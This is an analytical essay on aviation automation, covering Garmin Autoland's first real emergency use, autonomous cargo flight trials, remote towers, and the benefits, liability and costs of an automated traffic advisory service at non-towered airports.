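Autoland's only recorded use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, when a King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The case for the system therefore rests on its certification tests. The event is more informative about how automated radio calls fit in with other traffic.

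AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the broadcasts. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation", which was false, because both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave it engaged. On the emergency frequency, other crews also heard a pilot, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. Autoland also announced that the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land in 19 minutes. Both may have been correct, but a nearby pilot could not have predicted from them that the King Air would fly a wide circle to the southeast.

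The confusion did no harm because the tower controller cleared the airport for the King Air and told other pilots to wait. Autoland also transmits on the CTAF when it chooses an airport without a tower, but the other pilots there would have to understand the message and move out of the way themselves. Their rule would be simple because an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others, but an autonomous aircraft on a routine flight does not have that priority.

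The operator cited section 91.3 in defending the pilots' decision. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch the system off. The pilots therefore remained responsible for the flight. If both had been unconscious, nobody aboard could have exercised that responsibility.

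### Uncrewed cargo flights

Several companies are working toward routine flights without a pilot aboard. In October 2026, Reliable Robotics said that its modified Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, had taxied, taken off and landed autonomously at Albuquerque's international airport (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). Ryan (2026, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*) describes the aircraft as remotely piloted, so a person on the ground could still be responsible for it. FAA certification is unfinished, though investors now value the company at over $1 billion (Comoglio, 2026, *Reliable Robotics Raises $115M, Valuation Tops $1 Billion*).

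Joby's converted Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the country in September without control inputs from the safety pilot aboard (Ryan, 2026, *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*). Elroy Air's cargo drone, which can carry 500 pounds, flew out of a Louisiana airport with nobody aboard. Those were the first such flights under an FAA pilot program (Popa, 2026, *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*).

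Albuquerque and the Louisiana airport both have controllers, who can keep other traffic clear of a test aircraft. The flights there are good evidence that an aircraft can fly itself, but they hardly test whether it can operate among pilots who coordinate with each other by radio. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* names Reliable Robotics, Merlin Labs and Ribbit as companies interested in small regional airports. It also warns that human pilots may have to leave extra room around autonomous aircraft that ignore radio calls.

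An autonomous aircraft could avoid most misunderstandings by yielding to everyone, as small drones must, but this would delay its landing. Suppose it needs a four-minute gap between landings, and other aircraft arrive at random. Its average wait is a little over four minutes if another aircraft lands every three minutes on average, and almost nine if one lands every two. Such delays are tolerable at a quiet field but a problem at a busy one, and the waiting aircraft adds to the traffic.

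An automated controller could make this easier, because autonomous aircraft would follow every advisory. The controller could direct them around human-piloted aircraft and send the human pilots far fewer advisories.

### Remote towers and earlier advisory services

A remote tower keeps the human controller but replaces the view from the tower with camera video. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began directing traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport this way in 2015, and London City Airport moved its controllers to a center about 70 miles away in 2021. Controllers used a remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia, for several years, but the FAA ended the service in 2023 without certifying the equipment, and a mobile tower replaced it.

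A remote tower changes nothing about authority, since a certified controller still gives binding instructions. It does offer a way to share the cost if one controller serves several quiet airports, and its cameras could supply an automated controller with some of the positions it needs. Britain's NATS is testing an AI system named Aimee at Heathrow that watches the whole airfield through panoramic cameras and assists the controllers, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*

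Airports without towers have a longer history of advising pilots without controlling them. In Alaska, FAA flight service specialists at some fields tell pilots about the wind, the favored runway and known traffic, and pilots don't have to take part. Some airports have an automated station that transmits the weather or a radio check when a pilot clicks the microphone.

NASA went further in the early 2000s with its Small Aircraft Transportation System project, which it demonstrated at Danville, Virginia, in 2005. Software on the ground gave arriving aircraft a landing sequence at an airport with no tower, and pilots used cockpit displays to keep themselves apart, so that several aircraft could approach in cloud at once. Every participating aircraft needed a data link, whereas Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's system, ten years later, required only a voice radio. No airport appears to have put an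 automated service of that kind into use.

### The case for advising

The strongest practical argument for an advisory system is that an airport could start one without waiting for anyone else. Aircraft owners would not need to buy equipment, the FAA would not have to redesignate airspace, and pilots without radios could fly as before. If the system performed badly, the airport could switch it off and return to the current procedure the same day.

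An advisory system would also provide data on whether pilots comply with advice, which every model in this field lacks, because it could record each advisory and the aircraft's next move. Designers of a binding system would have to make an assumption about compliance before the system started. Autonomous aircraft need predictions of what human pilots will do, but flying them would provide no data on how pilots respond to advice. Starting with advisories therefore makes sense even if the eventual goal is binding control.

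Keeping the pilot in authority helps with safety as well as with the law. The pilot can see a yellow Cub that no sensor has detected and overrule advice that is wrong about the traffic, whereas a pilot under a binding instruction would first have to decide whether the situation was an emergency.

### Objections

Pilots may come to treat the system's silence as a sign that the way is clear. In the earlier example, the system leaves 28 of 100 conflicts unresolved, and 10 of those 28 (36 percent) involve an aircraft it cannot detect, compared with 10 percent of the original 100. Pilots should therefore look harder for aircraft without transmitters when the system is silent, but they are likely to do the opposite. Regular reminders of the system's limits would help but would take up radio time.

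One advisory a minute would raise the share of radio airtime in use at a busy airport from a quarter to a third, so three such airports on one frequency would fill it. The system therefore has to be silent by default, with a high advisory-cost ratio and no messages when the pilots have already coordinated among themselves. The busiest airports would need a frequency of their own. A cockpit display would avoid the problem for pilots who have one.

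**Liability.** An airport that offers no traffic service faces little liability when two aircraft collide, but starting one could change that. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for a lighthouse whose lamp had failed. The Coast Guard had no duty to run the lighthouse, but once ships relied on it, the Coast Guard had to run it with care. A town that provides an automated adviser could be liable for the same reason. Hiring a company to run it might not protect the town, because a German court held in 2006 that Germany was liable for the Überlingen collision even though a Swiss company was controlling the airspace. Congress could limit the liability by statute, and the system's recordings would at least show what each pilot had heard. Without such protection, a cautious airport manager would have good reason not to install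 the system.

Nobody has published what the system would cost per airport, but its benefit is easier to estimate. At the national rate for general aviation, an airport with four aircraft flying ten hours a day would have one mid-air collision in about 270 years. If each collision kills two people, the system prevents half of the collisions, and preventing a death is worth about $13 million (close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses), the system would be worth about $47,000 a year. It would be worth about $470,000 a year if collisions are ten times as frequent in traffic patterns as in general aviation overall.

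Halving the traffic cuts the number of collisions to about a quarter, because there are half as many aircraft and each meets half as many others. Preventing collisions could therefore never justify the expense at an airport with a few flights a day. The reasonable candidates are the busiest airports without towers, probably a few hundred of the roughly 4,500 public ones.

Some pilots will ignore the system because they resent an automated voice or suspect that it logs their landings for billing. The system can cope with a few of them by directing other aircraft around them, as it would for an aircraft without a radio. If most pilots ignored it, the system would be useless but not very dangerous, since they would fly as they do now. The calculation for two aircraft with a plan of their own suggests that the worst case is when about half the pilots follow the system and nobody on the frequency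 knows which ones do.
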